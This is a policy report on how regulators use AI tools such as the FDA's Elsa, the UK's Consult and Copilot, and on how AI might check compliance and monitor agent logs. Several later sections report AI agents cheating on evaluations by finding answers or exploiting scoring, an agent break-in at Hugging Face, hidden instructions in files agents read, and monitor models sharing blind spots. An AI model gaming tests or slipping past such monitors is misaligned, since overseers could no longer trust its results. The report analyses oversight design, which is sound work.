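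Besides Heimdall, the ECB has Athena, which searches and translates supervisory documents. In 2023 the ECB planned to add a large language model to it that could summarise the documents and answer questions. PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors* reports that McCaul counted 14 applications and platforms built in three years, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national supervisors. Staff also suggested more than 40 uses for generative AI in 2023. The ECB argues that supervisors need these tools partly because banks use AI themselves, and Vaintrob makes a similar argument about governments.

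Slides from the ECB present steady growth in use as a sign that the tools are in demand. But supervisors might like a tool because it is quick, even if it misses something important in one questionnaire out of 50. To measure Heimdall's accuracy, the ECB could have people read a few hundred randomly chosen questionnaires in full and compare their findings with Heimdall's.

### Elsa at the drug regulator

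The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. On 2 June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. According to AJMC (2025), staff can use Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code for databases, review clinical trial plans faster and identify priority targets for inspection. The FDA says that Elsa runs in a secure cloud and that its models don't train on data from the companies the agency regulates. These safeguards matter because drug companies send the agency trade secrets.

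Staff disagreed about Elsa almost immediately. Some considered it accurate and helpful, while others had received wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). In July, CNN published a more worrying account based on six unnamed current and former officials (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Three employees said Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one told CNN (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*).

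The FDA's replies about whether its AI tool, Elsa, can hallucinate are hard to reconcile. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, ran a headline in which the FDA said it can't. But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa can hallucinate and compared it to other large language models.

Six people's accounts are good evidence that Elsa made such mistakes, but not of how often it made them. They also don't describe the current version, since the FDA released several updates over the following months. After those updates, staff still had to gather data and enter it by hand.

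Invented studies are also easier to catch than misreported results. A reviewer can search for a cited study and find within a minute or two that it doesn't exist. To check whether Elsa has described a real study's results correctly, she has to read the study herself, so Elsa saves her very little time.

Invented studies have also appeared in a published report from a US government commission. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* describes an analysis by the news outlet NOTUS, which found that at least seven of the cited studies didn't exist and that the report misrepresented many more. Gizmodo didn't know whether the commission had used Elsa. Nobody appears to have looked up every reference before publication, although that is one of the easiest checks to make.

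### What auditors can do with AI

Auditors have to be stricter about evidence than most officials. GAO writes the standards for audits of the US government, which inspectors general also follow. The standards require enough appropriate evidence to support each finding, and a chatbot's summary of an invoice would be much weaker evidence than the invoice itself.

An auditor can still use AI to decide what to check. Suppose an inspector general is looking for improper charges in a contractor's 20,000 invoices. A model flags 400 of them, and her staff compare those with the contract and the delivery records. If 60 are improper, her report can cite the records for each one. The other 340 were false alarms, which took her staff some time to check but harmed nobody.

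The 19,600 invoices that the model didn't flag are a bigger problem. If her staff check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are improper. But 1 per cent would be 196 invoices, more than three times as many as the 60 she found, so she can report only that there were at least 60 improper charges.

### Sorting 50,000 comments

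Regulators and ministries usually ask for comments before they change a rule, and then have to read the replies. The British government holds around 600 such consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI team built a tool called Consult to help read them.

Consult looks through all the responses to a question and suggests a list of themes, such as "would increase costs". The officials running the consultation then edit the list. A large language model assigns each response to one or more of the approved themes. A dashboard shows how common each theme is and lets officials read the original responses.

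The best-known use of Consult, a government-built AI tool, was in the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry, after which the government decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking its work.

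That is less than two seconds of checking per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* confirms that reviewers checked a sample. National Technology News' *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat* reports that the commission's team also read responses from stakeholders in detail by hand. This seems a sensible division of labour, because the number of people who raise a point is a poor guide to its importance. If a regulator proposed a reporting rule for AI companies, a response from one engineer who spotted a loophole might be more useful than 10,000 responses from people who said they were worried about AI.

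### Does Consult agree with people?

The fullest test of Consult, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They saw each response with the themes Consult had chosen for it and could add or remove themes. For 17,000 of the responses, two people did this independently.

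The evaluation measures agreement with an F1 score from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also chose (R) with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted (P), using the formula F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R). If a reviewer thinks themes A and C apply and Consult chose only A, then R is 0.5, P is 1 and the score is 0.67.

| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
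|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. It also found that the reviewers' changes moved a theme by only half a place in the order on average, and moved only four of 140 common themes by more than two places. Consult did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities.

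The comparison with two reviewers is weaker than it looks, because both reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose each reviewer leaves 73 per cent of the answers unchanged, and they choose which to change independently. Only 53 per cent of answers would be left unchanged by both (0.73 × 0.73), and the reviewers would agree on the rest only if they happened to make the same change. Consult would then be closer to each reviewer than the reviewers were to each other, even if it were no better than a third person. The reviewers might also have chosen different themes if they had started with a blank form.

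A smaller part of the evaluation, in which Consult sorted responses that a campaign had collected through its own website, gives another reason for caution. When two people reviewed each response, Consult's scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below their agreement with each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, the score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging. A better list of themes may explain some of the rise, but reviewers may also have become more willing to accept Consult's sorting.

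The test on the water review had a different weakness, because it gave Consult two chances to match a group of experts and gave each group only one. Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller in the F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between human reviewers.

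Consult is probably good enough to show which concerns are common, since the rankings stayed almost the same even when reviewers made large changes. To show that it interprets responses as well as a person does, the government would need reviewers to choose their own themes before seeing Consult's.

### How much time does it save?

The largest British trial tested a general assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Twelve government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and that 82 per cent wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

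This figure comes from the staff's own estimates, not from timing their work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them chose a range for how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes, so they may have understated the savings of the heaviest users.

A bigger problem is that enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer the survey. In a typical month of the trial, about a fifth of the people with a licence didn't use Copilot, but only 2 per cent of those who answered said they had never used it. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average saving would be about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the true average could easily be well below 26 minutes.

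The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot for a week, and 300 let the department analyse their diaries. The department counted the time as lost if somebody hadn't used Copilot's output or had done a task only because Copilot was available. Counting time this way reduced average savings on editing documents from 1.7 hours a task to 0.4, and savings on presentations from 0.8 hours to nothing.

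A saving of 26 minutes a day also looks high given the department's usage data. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would need to have saved about 23 minutes. This is only a rough check, since the department warns that its results aren't comparable with those of other departments.

Researchers then watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Another analyst marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it.

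| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Each group had two or three people, so one unusually good or bad participant could change any of these averages, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. Still, the diaries suggested that Copilot saved time on data analysis, while people using it in the observed sessions were slower and less accurate. If staff can believe a tool is helping when it isn't, a regulator shouldn't choose tools based on satisfaction surveys.

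The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, although it collected little data on this. Some staff used the time for harder work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Staff in legal and policy roles found Copilot less useful than those in human resources and communications, because legal and policy work needed more context and precision. Regulatory investigations are closer to legal and policy work, so the staff who carry them out might save less time than the average civil servant.

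### A regulator's test from 2024

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran one of the better-designed early tests. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services had Meta's Llama2-70B model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, focusing on their comments about ASIC. Staff did the same task with the same instructions, according to Riotact (2024).

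Five ASIC employees marked the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The human summaries got 61 of 75 points (81 per cent) and the model's got 35 (47 per cent), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors found the model's summaries wordy and sometimes wrong, and generally agreed that using them could create more work than it saved. ASIC's chair told senators that the model's work was bland but not misleading. According to Amazon's draft report, however, some of the summaries contained misleading information.

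Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected the trial involved AI, so they may have marked some summaries down for sounding like a machine. ASIC also said that the testers had spent only one week adjusting the model and its instructions, and that it expected later models to do better.

Language models have probably become better at summarising since ASIC tested one. *Green summarisation*, from Britain's environment department (Defra), mentions earlier trials in which large language models produced high-quality summaries. In sessions the Department for Business and Trade held in early 2025, people who used Copilot wrote more accurate summaries than people who didn't. But the Copilot users could correct its mistakes, while ASIC tested a model by itself.

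All of these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of models in late 2026. ASIC's scores are especially outdated, but its method is still worth copying because another regulator could repeat it on a current model with a sample of its own documents and a few assessors.

### Does human review catch the errors?

Regulators usually promise that a person will check whatever the AI produces. These checks are less reassuring because of automation bias, which can lead people to miss problems the machine didn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Experiments in flight simulators have found both errors. In experiments with mammograms, even experienced radiologists made many more mistakes when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong answer. Human review is therefore not a complete safeguard, although expertise helps.

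The British trials give some idea of how people check the AI's work, though they weren't designed to measure automation bias. Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. They spent longer on long responses and changed 27 per cent of Consult's answers, so they weren't approving everything. Nobody knows how many mistakes they overlooked, because the evaluation treated whatever a reviewer approved as correct.

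The Copilot diaries have the same limitation. In the Department for Business and Trade, 22 per cent of respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, while 43 per cent had not. Some of the 43 per cent may have been using it for simple jobs such as correcting the tone of an email, and others may have believed false information. Staff admitted in interviews that they didn't check everything, especially output that nobody else was going to see.

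As models improve, reviewers can become worse at catching their mistakes. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the 500 mistakes, leaving 200. A new model gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the reviewers have grown used to correct answers and catch only 30 per cent of the 100 mistakes, leaving 70. The new model makes 80 per cent fewer mistakes, but the number that reviewers miss falls by only 65 per cent.

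A regulator could give staff cases with planted mistakes and count how many they catch. To see how far the AI had misled them, it could give other staff the same cases without the AI's answers and compare the two groups' error rates. It could repeat the experiment each time it changed its model.

An official can check a claim much faster if the software shows her the passage it came from. In the 20,000-person trial, agents built with Copilot struggled to identify exactly which documents in a folder they had used for an answer. This is a serious fault for a regulator, because the official must then search the folder herself or trust the answer.

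### Where errors are cheap to catch

The cost of using AI depends on what happens when it is wrong, and this varies a lot from task to task:

| Task | A typical mistake | Who would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | An irrelevant result | The person searching, within seconds |
| Sorting public comments | A comment under the wrong theme | Anyone who reads the comments under that theme |
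| Writing a first draft | An invented reference | A colleague who looks up the references |
| Choosing whom to inspect | A dangerous factory ranked as low risk | Possibly nobody until an accident |
| Finding that a company broke a rule | An email taken out of context | The company, if it can afford to contest the finding |
| Setting a penalty | A fine based on a wrong fact | The company or a court, after months of argument |

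Regulators can use AI fairly freely for the tasks in the first three rows, provided somebody checks the results. Search is a partial exception because, as when a reporter searches leaked files, finding no example can't support a claim that none exists.

An official who makes findings of fact or sets penalties needs to have read the original evidence and be able to explain the decision. AI can help find that evidence, but an official who sees only a summary can't tell what it left out. Officials also need to watch for AI drafts that become findings without being checked against the evidence. An inspector might ask an AI to summarize a company's emails, paste a sentence from the summary into a report and pass the report to a lawyer, who assumes that the inspector read the emails. An agency could prevent this by requiring every factual statement in a decision to cite an original document that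 a named official has read.

Elsa, an AI tool, already helps the FDA choose inspection priorities, but mistakes in this kind of work are among the hardest to catch. If the software wrongly ranks a factory as dangerous, the inspector makes an unnecessary visit and corrects the mistake, but a factory wrongly ranked as safe gets no visit. Its record then stays clean, and the software may rank it as safe again the next year. A regulator that uses AI to rank its targets should therefore still inspect some of the low-ranked ones at random.

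## Could AI do part of the supervision of AI itself?

The products AI companies sell may be able to do much of the work that rules on AI create. In automated compliance, a regulated company uses AI to do the work a rule requires. A regulator could also use AI to read the company's submissions or to search records of what AI agents did. Most of these uses are still only proposed, but researchers have started testing how well models read such submissions.

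### Rules that wait for the tools

Legislators who regulate AI early may burden companies for little benefit, and those who wait may act too late. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that progress in AI could ease this dilemma. One favours significant regulation and the other a lighter touch for now, but they agree that much of the burden consists of testing and paperwork, which AI should make cheaper. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, cite estimates that checking one high-risk system against the EU's AI Act can currently take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500.

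AI tools that make compliance cheaper help only if they exist by the time the rule applies. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until AI can do the compliance work well enough at a stated price.

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that makes an amateur much likelier to succeed in engineering a pathogen. Experts now test for this ability largely by hand, which a small company may not be able to afford. The law would take effect one month after the US secretary of commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

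- wrongly includes no more than 1 per cent of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1 per cent of those inside it;
- is available to every company the law covers, on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 a model;
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The figures are placeholders for legislators to change. Many existing AI laws apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, which spares small companies but doesn't limit what the others pay. A trigger would cap the cost for everyone and give software companies a reason to build the tools.

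It could also help settle a political argument. O'Keefe and Frazier's shorter version in Lawfare, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, describes a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit to accepting it later. A fixed starting date would work less well because nobody knows how fast AI will improve.

### Would a trigger work?

The most obvious danger is that AI develops harmful abilities before it can automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, but think that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. The Hugging Face break-in makes their argument less reassuring. In July 2026 agents could already attack a real company, while the best AI assistants still get about one in ten questions about the AI Act at least partly wrong.

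The secretary of commerce might also never make the determination. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that their sample text doesn't require a decision and that an administration hostile to regulation could put it off for years. Legislators could add a deadline or give the decision to someone else.

Even a willing secretary would struggle to verify the 1 per cent limits. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. There aren't 300 separately developed models of that kind. The secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the limit would mean little. A trigger looks more workable for a duty such as filing a complete incident report, because officials could test the tools on hundreds of real or realistic examples.

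O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the automated test in their example to train a model to engineer pathogens, by rewarding the model whenever its score went up.

### What stays expensive

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about costs. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that most regulations will in effect impose no compliance burden. He finds that complying with the AI Act mainly requires companies to understand a long text, describe their systems, summarise their data and write instructions. AI could do at least part of each task.

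His claim is narrower than it sounds, because he counts only the work of complying, not the changes a law forces a company to make. If a law made developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, the paperwork might take an afternoon, but the delay could cost a lot of money, and software couldn't shorten it.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the costs to remain than Ohm does. They think AI agents could test other models for weaknesses, run safety evaluations, follow changes in the law, draft reports and write to regulators. But agents couldn't guard a data centre, and some safety testing depends on people trying to break a model by hand. Ohm adds that AI can't replace a board's scrutiny or a public consultation, or fix a badly drafted rule.

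Ohm answers doubts about AI's reliability by arguing that if AI can't even do routine compliance work, the case for regulating it is stronger. That may be true, but a small company would still have to pay lawyers in the meantime. More usefully, he warns his own side that if compliance costs almost nothing, legislators may write rules so complicated that only machines can follow them.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) goes further and argues that people can't keep large, constantly changing AI systems within the law by hand. It outlines a research programme for software with two parts. An "Inspector" examines an AI system and reports any breach, and a "Mechanic" repairs the system, for example by removing faulty training data. The two repeat this until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. If they get stuck in this loop, the software might pause the AI system.

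The company could own the Mechanic while a regulator ran the Inspector as an outside check. But the Inspector would need complete, up-to-date and verified information. Marino and Lane say that verifying data from outsiders is an unsolved problem, particularly where the Inspector can't see the data. They also concede that experts disagree about how to measure some of the things the AI Act demands, and that compliance may not always have a yes-or-no answer. Their paper is therefore a research plan rather than a description of a product regulators could buy.

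O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding companies that properly use approved compliance tools, perhaps with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. The presumption is safer because a regulator can rebut it with evidence, whereas fewer inspections would leave the regulator with less evidence.

### Comparing a system card with the law

A regulator could start with system cards, which companies already publish. Officials would turn the law into a list of questions, such as whether the card explains how the company tested the model's hacking skills. An AI would then search the card for a passage that answers each question. A Senate aide could use a chatbot in the same way on OpenAI's reply to Senator Hawley.

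A simple word search would do this badly, because companies organise their documents differently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Their system, in which several AI agents agree on a score, then assessed the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored less than 60 per cent.

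A regulator could check every card on the day it came out, at a cost of six cents per model. But these scores measure how complete the documentation is, so a company could score well by fully describing poor tests.

A regulator hardly needs AI for the first step in tracking changes to a safety policy, because ordinary software can mark every word that differs between two versions. A patient reporter can do the same by hand with two copies of a launch page. A model could then sort the differences by importance, ranking a change from "we will pause training" to "we may pause training" above a corrected spelling. If it sorted them badly, the regulator would still have the full list.

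### How well do models read compliance documents?

Marino and colleagues tested AI models on the harder task of judging whether a document shows that a system obeys the law. An AI model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for imaginary high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring or hiring software. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the AI Act. Ten AI models then rated the same extracts.

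Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human ratings, scoring 0.863 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. OpenAI's smaller o3 mini scored 0.624. It was more generous to the companies than the experts were on 54 per cent of extracts and harsher on fewer than 2 per cent. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on their other measures.

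Leniency is the worse fault, as it is in choosing whom to inspect, because a company that gets an unfair pass won't complain. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard. On one credit-scoring extract, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5, and no court had yet interpreted the Act. Real documentation is probably longer and messier than these extracts, but companies rarely publish it.

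*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a newer test in which eight AI assistants, five of them built specially for such work, answered 110 questions about the AI Act. Depending on the assistant, between 63 and 90 per cent of answers met every criterion. The best specialist product beat a general OpenAI model with a basic document search by less than one percentage point, although it cited the exact paragraphs more reliably. A regulator considering buying a specialist product should therefore try a general one first.

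Another AI model marked the answers. Such judges can favour long answers or answers from models like themselves, and OpenAI made both this judge and the models in two of the three general assistants. A person checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The questions covered the law as of 1 May 2026, and an amendment took effect in July, so an assistant that did well could still give an official outdated deadlines unless somebody updated it.

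### Searching what agents did

Agents produce far more text than system cards contain. An agent's log, or transcript, records its messages, the tools it used and what happened next. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how staff checked 6,390 test transcripts, many of them as long as dozens of printed pages, for faults in the tests as well as in the models. For example, UK AISI had told its agents to use a tool at every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. Several others often gave up on difficult tasks. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have concluded that these agents lacked ability.

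CAISSI, then called CAISI, had run too many tests of AI agents for people to read every transcript, so it built a tool in which language models read them first to look for cheating. The tool found several cases in CAISI's past evaluations where agents had cheated, either by finding the solution instead of working it out or by exploiting how the test was scored. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so those cases were real, but this check can't show how many others the tool missed.

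CAISI also warns that spot checks may not catch rare behaviour. If one transcript in 1,000 contains cheating, an official who reads 500 at random has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no cheating, whereas AI can at least read every transcript.

### Flags for courts and committees

Forethought proposes applying the same method to governments. The US government would keep comprehensive logs of how it uses AI, and these would count as federal records, which agencies have a legal duty to preserve. Since AI suppliers are often not allowed to keep their government customers' data, an agency's log could be the only record of what its AI agents did.

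Under the same proposal, software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems to an oversight body outside the agency. Forethought suggests congressional committees for this role, or something like the secret court that approves surveillance for American intelligence agencies. It also wants GAO to have more capacity to examine AI in national security, and national security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress.

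Automatic flags are attractive in secret work, where outsiders may not know enough to ask a question. But somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious and read the flags, and an agency that controlled the definition could make it very narrow.

### A million actions

A checker that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. Suppose a government's agents take 1,000,000 logged actions, of which 1,000 are improper. The checker catches 95 per cent of the improper actions, or 950, and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 proper ones, or 9,990. Only about 9 per cent of its 10,940 flags are correct.

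If an official needs ten minutes to judge each flag, reviewing them all takes about 1,820 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Without the checker, reviewing all million actions at the same speed would take more than 90 people a year. The number of staff needed also depends on how quickly the agents act. One official could keep up if the million actions took a year, but the office would need 12 people if they took a month and about 250 if they took a day.

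The office could run a second checker on the flagged actions and send people only those that both checkers flag. The benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

| Set-up | Flags for people to read | Share that are right | Improper actions missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10,940 | 9% | 50 | 1,820 |
| Second checker, equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes | about 1,000 | 90% | about 98 | 167 |
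| Second checker that repeats half the false alarms | about 5,900 | 16% | about 60 | 990 |

The last row assumes that the second checker confirms 99 per cent of the correct flags. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, the reading takes about a month instead of a year, but the number of missed improper actions nearly doubles. An office that most wants to avoid missing improper actions could instead run the second checker on the actions the first one passed. With unrelated mistakes, the second checker would find about 47 of the 50 missed cases and add nearly 9,900 false alarms.

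The rarer the misconduct, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. If only ten of the million actions were improper, one checker would still raise about 10,000 flags, of which roughly one in 1,000 would be correct. An order to spy on a political opponent is presumably rarer than a small breach of purchasing rules. An official tired by a few hundred false alarms might well dismiss the real one.

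A congressional committee or a court could not work through 10,000 flags without staff to sort them first. If those staff worked for the agency under review, they might hold back the most embarrassing flags. An inspector general or GAO could do the sorting instead and tell the committee how many flags had come in and how many it had passed on. Grouping the flags by task would also help, since one misbehaving AI agent might account for hundreds of them.

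The office also needs to know how many improper actions the checker misses, and it would learn little by reading unflagged actions at random. With 50 improper actions among 989,060 unflagged ones, an official would have to read about 20,000 to expect to find one. It would be quicker to plant 200 staged cases in the logs and count how many the checker catches.

### Writing for the machine

Companies that know software will read their reports can write them to suit the software. Marino and colleagues mention the risk that developers will adjust their documentation to get a good result. Marino and Lane's loop could make this easier, because its Mechanic may edit documents as well as data and models, and it tries again whenever the Inspector finds a problem. If changing a sentence and retraining a model would both pass the Inspector's check, changing the sentence takes much less work.

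O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to companies that mislead or manipulate a compliance tool. That is sensible, but a regulator would still have to notice when a company did this. To help with that, it could keep its own checker private, change the questions from time to time, and have people read some of the reports that passed.

But keeping the test secret conflicts with the trigger. O'Keefe and Frazier want the approved test to be available to every company, partly so that small ones can afford to comply, and any company that can run the test can also practise on it. A regulator could publish one tool for companies and keep another for its own checks, but a company that passed the public test and failed the private one would reasonably want to know why.

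### Shared blind spots

The table above shows how much depends on whether two checkers make the same mistakes, and some evidence suggests that AI systems do. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, the assistants tended to fail on the same questions. One question concerned a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and uses it under its own brand. The assistants' answers failed at least one criterion in 39 of 48 judgements, typically because they left out the duties of a company that uses an AI system, as opposed to one that supplies it. Taking the majority answer from several assistants would probably have given an official the same mistake and more confidence in it.

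Some of the agreement may come from how the answers were marked. On the two questions that the assistants failed most often, the markers wanted a clear "no" and the assistants tended to answer "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues admit that these failures may partly reflect the question-writer's taste.

The problem could be worse when a model checks an agent built on a similar model. If both models learned to treat a shortcut as normal, the checker may not report it. An office could reduce this risk by using checkers from different developers, adding simple fixed rules such as "flag any attempt to delete a log", and testing each checker on cases that the others missed.

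### What only an inspection can reveal

A checker can read only what somebody recorded and handed over, so it would miss anything a company's agents did outside the logging system.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR listed what a thorough outside investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce what they did, see complete transcripts, and interview staff. They should also be able to use AI to search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training. A deeper investigation might remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

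AI could do much of the searching, but someone with enough authority would first have to get the investigators access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Investigators on site can ask an engineer what worried her before a test began, which she may never have written down.

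## What would faster adoption take?

People at an AI company can use a new model before anyone outside has heard of it. A regulator or committee that wants to use the same model, for example to search AI agents' logs, first has to find the money, buy the product, get security approval, organize its documents, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most of these steps exist for good reasons, but together they can take so long that the model is out of date before staff can use it.

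### From release to first use

An office can buy a few subscriptions from its existing budget, as House offices do, but a larger purchase usually has to wait for the next budget. The US fiscal year starts in October, so the Congress that convenes in January 2027 will mostly be deciding what agencies can spend from that October.

Congress could also attach fewer conditions to the money. The Pentagon has to label its spending as research, procurement or maintenance. Software companies do all three at once, so purchases routinely stall for months and some never happen, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Since 2019 a pilot scheme has let the Pentagon use small amounts of research money to buy and maintain software. The institute wants Congress to let the Pentagon buy AI in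 the same way.

The agency then has to sign a contract under federal purchasing rules, which are long and strict, and many AI companies have little experience with them. Congress has given the Pentagon and a few civilian agencies "other transaction authority", which allows more flexible contracts. The Pentagon now uses it by default for AI, and the institute wants Congress to extend it across the government. That would probably help regulators buy AI faster, but a contract written in a hurry may omit terms an auditor will want later, such as a duty to keep logs of what an AI agent did. Vaintrob recommends standard terms for AI contracts, which could save time and include such a duty.

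The administration has also changed purchasing rules to exclude products it considers ideologically biased. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop agencies buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. There are security arguments for such a ban, but it would leave fewer models for an office that wanted to run one on its own machines, where no supplier could see its questions.

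Britain has avoided some of this by employing engineers to build tools inside government. Its Incubator for AI built the consultation tool Consult, and the European Central Bank has built its own supervisory software. A government that builds a tool still has to obtain a model and maintain the software, but it can change the tool without negotiating a new contract. An American regulator would need engineers on its own staff to do the same.

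Security approval is the best-documented cause of delay. The Senate did not clear any chatbot for official data until March 2026, and approval in the House can take more than a year. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, relies on private assessors because there are too many products for the government to check alone. Vaintrob wants agencies to accept each other's approvals. Suppliers can also put a model inside a system that an agency has already approved. OpenAI tried this in January 2025 with ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their existing Microsoft cloud.

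Agents are harder to approve than chatbots, partly because the files they read may contain hidden instructions. CAISI has found that such worries already hold back agencies' use of agents. The America First Policy Institute wants NIST to publish security guidance in tiers, so that an agent filing routine forms doesn't need the same protection as one handling intelligence. This seems sensible, and legislatures could use the same tiers. An office also needs a rule for new versions, since suppliers replace their models every few months. It could approve the service once and then run the same short set of tests on each new model, instead of repeating the whole approval process.

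The tool then needs documents it can read. Government data is often scattered across incompatible systems. Vaintrob recommends common standards and better-funded chief data officers, but these could take years. An investigating committee can get readable documents sooner by telling a company to deliver searchable files, numbered in order, with dates and senders attached. This costs the committee nothing, but it has to specify the format before the documents arrive.

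Training takes much less time, but somebody has to provide it. Vaintrob suggests rewarding staff for experimenting with AI where mistakes would do little harm. Any office head could start tomorrow by setting aside an afternoon for staff to try AI on published documents.

Hiring specialists is harder. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 limit at $195,200 for most federal salaries and $250,600 for a small number of senior posts, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Many specialists would also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies before taking a government job. That rule makes recruiting harder, but it would be worse for a regulator's staff to own shares in AI companies.

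Finally, the office must decide what records to keep and who is responsible for the result. Vaintrob wants clear lines between low-risk and high-risk uses, and thinks vague labels such as "rights impacting" make officials hesitate. For an investigation, staff should save the instructions they gave, the answers they got and the exact version of the model. The supplier may have withdrawn that model by the time a company challenges the findings, in which case nobody could repeat the search.

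Much of the delay comes from doing the steps of adoption one after another. Suppose an office waits nine months for money, then three for a contract, then 12 for security approval. It gets the tool after two years. If it started the security check when it asked for the money, it would get the tool after one. If capability doubles every four months, starting the check earlier would cut the companies' lead from a factor of 64 to a factor of eight. The office could organize its data and train its staff in the same year.

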